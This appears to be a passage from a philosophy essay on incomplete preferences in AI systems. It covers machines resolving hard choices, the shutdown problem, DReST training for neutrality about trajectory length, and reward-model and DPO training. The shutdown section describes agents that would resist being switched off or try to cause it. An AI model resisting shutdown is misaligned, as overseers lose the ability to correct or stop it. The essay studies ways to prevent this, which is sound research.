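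### Can a machine settle a hard choice?

None of these rules gives the agent a preference it lacked. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem. He defines resolving a hard choice as going from having no preference to having one through deliberation. If Sartre's student tosses a coin, he acts but still has no preference. If he thinks about his situation and decides to fight, he may change what he cares about and what kind of person he is.

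Wang argues that current machines cannot resolve choices in this way, because they can't revise their objectives as people can. Some systems modify their own reward models, but only within learning procedures that people designed for human purposes. He admits that he relies on expert opinion for this claim, since it is hard to prove that no such technology exists.

Chang instead argues in *Hard Choices* that when the reasons a person already has leave two options on a par, the person can create a new reason by committing to one of them. Someone choosing between philosophy and law might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. That excitement was already a reason to choose philosophy, but the commitment makes it a further reason, which may settle the choice. Chang also allows that a person may drift into one career without committing to it, but she thinks it would be irrational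 to choose between careers by tossing a coin.

A commitment of this kind does not bind the person later. Chang says someone can commit to building a life with George and withdraw the commitment a moment later. Such a commitment therefore does not protect anyone from money pumps. A traveller could give up x+ because she had committed to South Africa, change her mind, and then accept x.

There is also reason to doubt that a machine should make commitments for the people it serves. On Chang's account, a commitment creates reasons because the person puts her own will behind it. If the booking agent committed to South Africa, that would not give the traveller a reason to go there. The agent would do better to describe the trade-off and let her decide.

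Wang considers cases where nobody is available to decide and a random pick seems inappropriate. Randomizing disconnects what an agent does from its reasons, so it may be hard to hold the agent accountable for the result. This gives some reason to build machines that can resolve hard choices, but only if machines can be accountable, which most philosophers doubt. But Wang points out that machines whose objectives can change could drift away from human goals and would be harder to interpret. People may also want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves. He leaves the question open, which seems right because the case for machine accountability is still too weak to support much.

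### Training an agent to have no preference

Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, needs a single number to reduce or increase. Researchers working on the shutdown problem use a scalar reward to train agents that have no preference between certain outcomes, which tests whether an agent trained this way must end up with a complete ranking.

The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to cause it. Benavoli and colleagues summarise Thornley's proof that this is difficult. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to be pressed, or to stay unpressed, will try to bring about the outcome it prefers, and agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Benavoli and colleagues propose to solve the problem by giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority over every other task.

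Thornley's solution relies on gaps in the agent's preferences instead. The agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length. It may prefer doing more work in ten minutes to doing less in the same time, but it should have no preference between a history of ten minutes and one of twenty. Since being switched off shortens its history, the agent would have no reason to resist.

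*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way, building on Thornley's work from 2024 and 2025. They placed the agents in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares, and used a reward called DReST ("Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories"), which gives an agent less reward for repeating a length it has already chosen.

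A simplified version shows why this leads to random choice. Suppose an agent plays two rounds, and can make each one short or long. It cannot remember the first round while playing the second. Each round earns 1 if the agent does as well as possible for that length, but the second earns only 0.5 if it has the same length as the first. If the agent chooses "long" with probability p, its expected total is

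2 − 0.5(p² + (1 − p)²).

An agent that always chooses "long" gets a total reward of 1.5. One that chooses "long" 80 per cent of the time gets 1.66, and one that chooses each length half the time gets 1.75, the highest possible total. The scalar reward therefore trains the agent to choose both lengths equally often.

The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both Neutrality, which measures how evenly an agent chooses among lengths, and Usefulness, which measures how well it pursues its goal at each length. This is good evidence that the method works in small environments, but we cannot infer from gridworlds whether a more capable agent would keep the same pattern in unfamiliar situations.

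This method uses reward to produce a pattern of behaviour, not to measure how good each history is. In the simplified version, the same long round earns 1 after a short round and 0.5 after another long one.

The small-improvement test suggests that the agent is not simply indifferent between the two lengths. If long rounds started to offer twice as much of whatever the agent collects, an indifferent agent would choose them every time. But the simplified reward depends only on how the agent's result compares with the best possible result for each length, so the best policy still chooses each length half the time.

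A better objection is that the agent still has a complete ranking of whole policies. It learns to maximise its expected total reward over both rounds, and those totals rank every policy it could follow. Choosing at random within a round is then the best way to maximise a single number. This is true of the training procedure, but it doesn't follow that the trained agent wants a high total. Training selects behaviour that earns reward, and the resulting agent may simply choose at random. For someone worried about shutdown, how the agent behaves matters more than whether a ranking of policies could explain its behaviour.

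### When the score is the goal

Reward models are a harder case, because developers train the chatbot to raise the score that the reward model gives its replies. That score becomes the standard of success, even if nobody believes it measures goodness, and it places all replies on one scale, including those that people leave unranked.

DReST avoids the problem because its designers knew which outcomes the agent should leave unranked and built the reward around them. An ordinary reward model scores a reply the same however often the chatbot has given it, so training favours y if y scores even slightly more than x. This happens whether the difference in scores reflects a preference or came from fitting scores to unranked options.

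Developers could instead train the policy only on comparisons that express a preference. Suppose a chatbot starts by recommending each of the four trips 25 per cent of the time. Its developers then train it using DPO, with β at 1, on only two pairs, x+ over x and y+ over y. In each pair, people choose the trip with the bonus 90 per cent of the time. If training leaves the balance between the countries unchanged, the chatbot will recommend x+ and y+ 45 per cent of the time each, and x and y 5 per cent each, so it will favour the better version of each trip without favouring either country.

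Even so, the policy does not represent the gaps in the traveller's ranking. Because it recommends x+ nine times as often as y, the scores implied by DPO predict that people would choose x+ over y 90 per cent of the time, although the traveller does not prefer x+ to y. A developer who used the policy only to suggest trips might never notice the error, but one who used the implied scores to decide which swaps the traveller would pay for would get the wrong answer.
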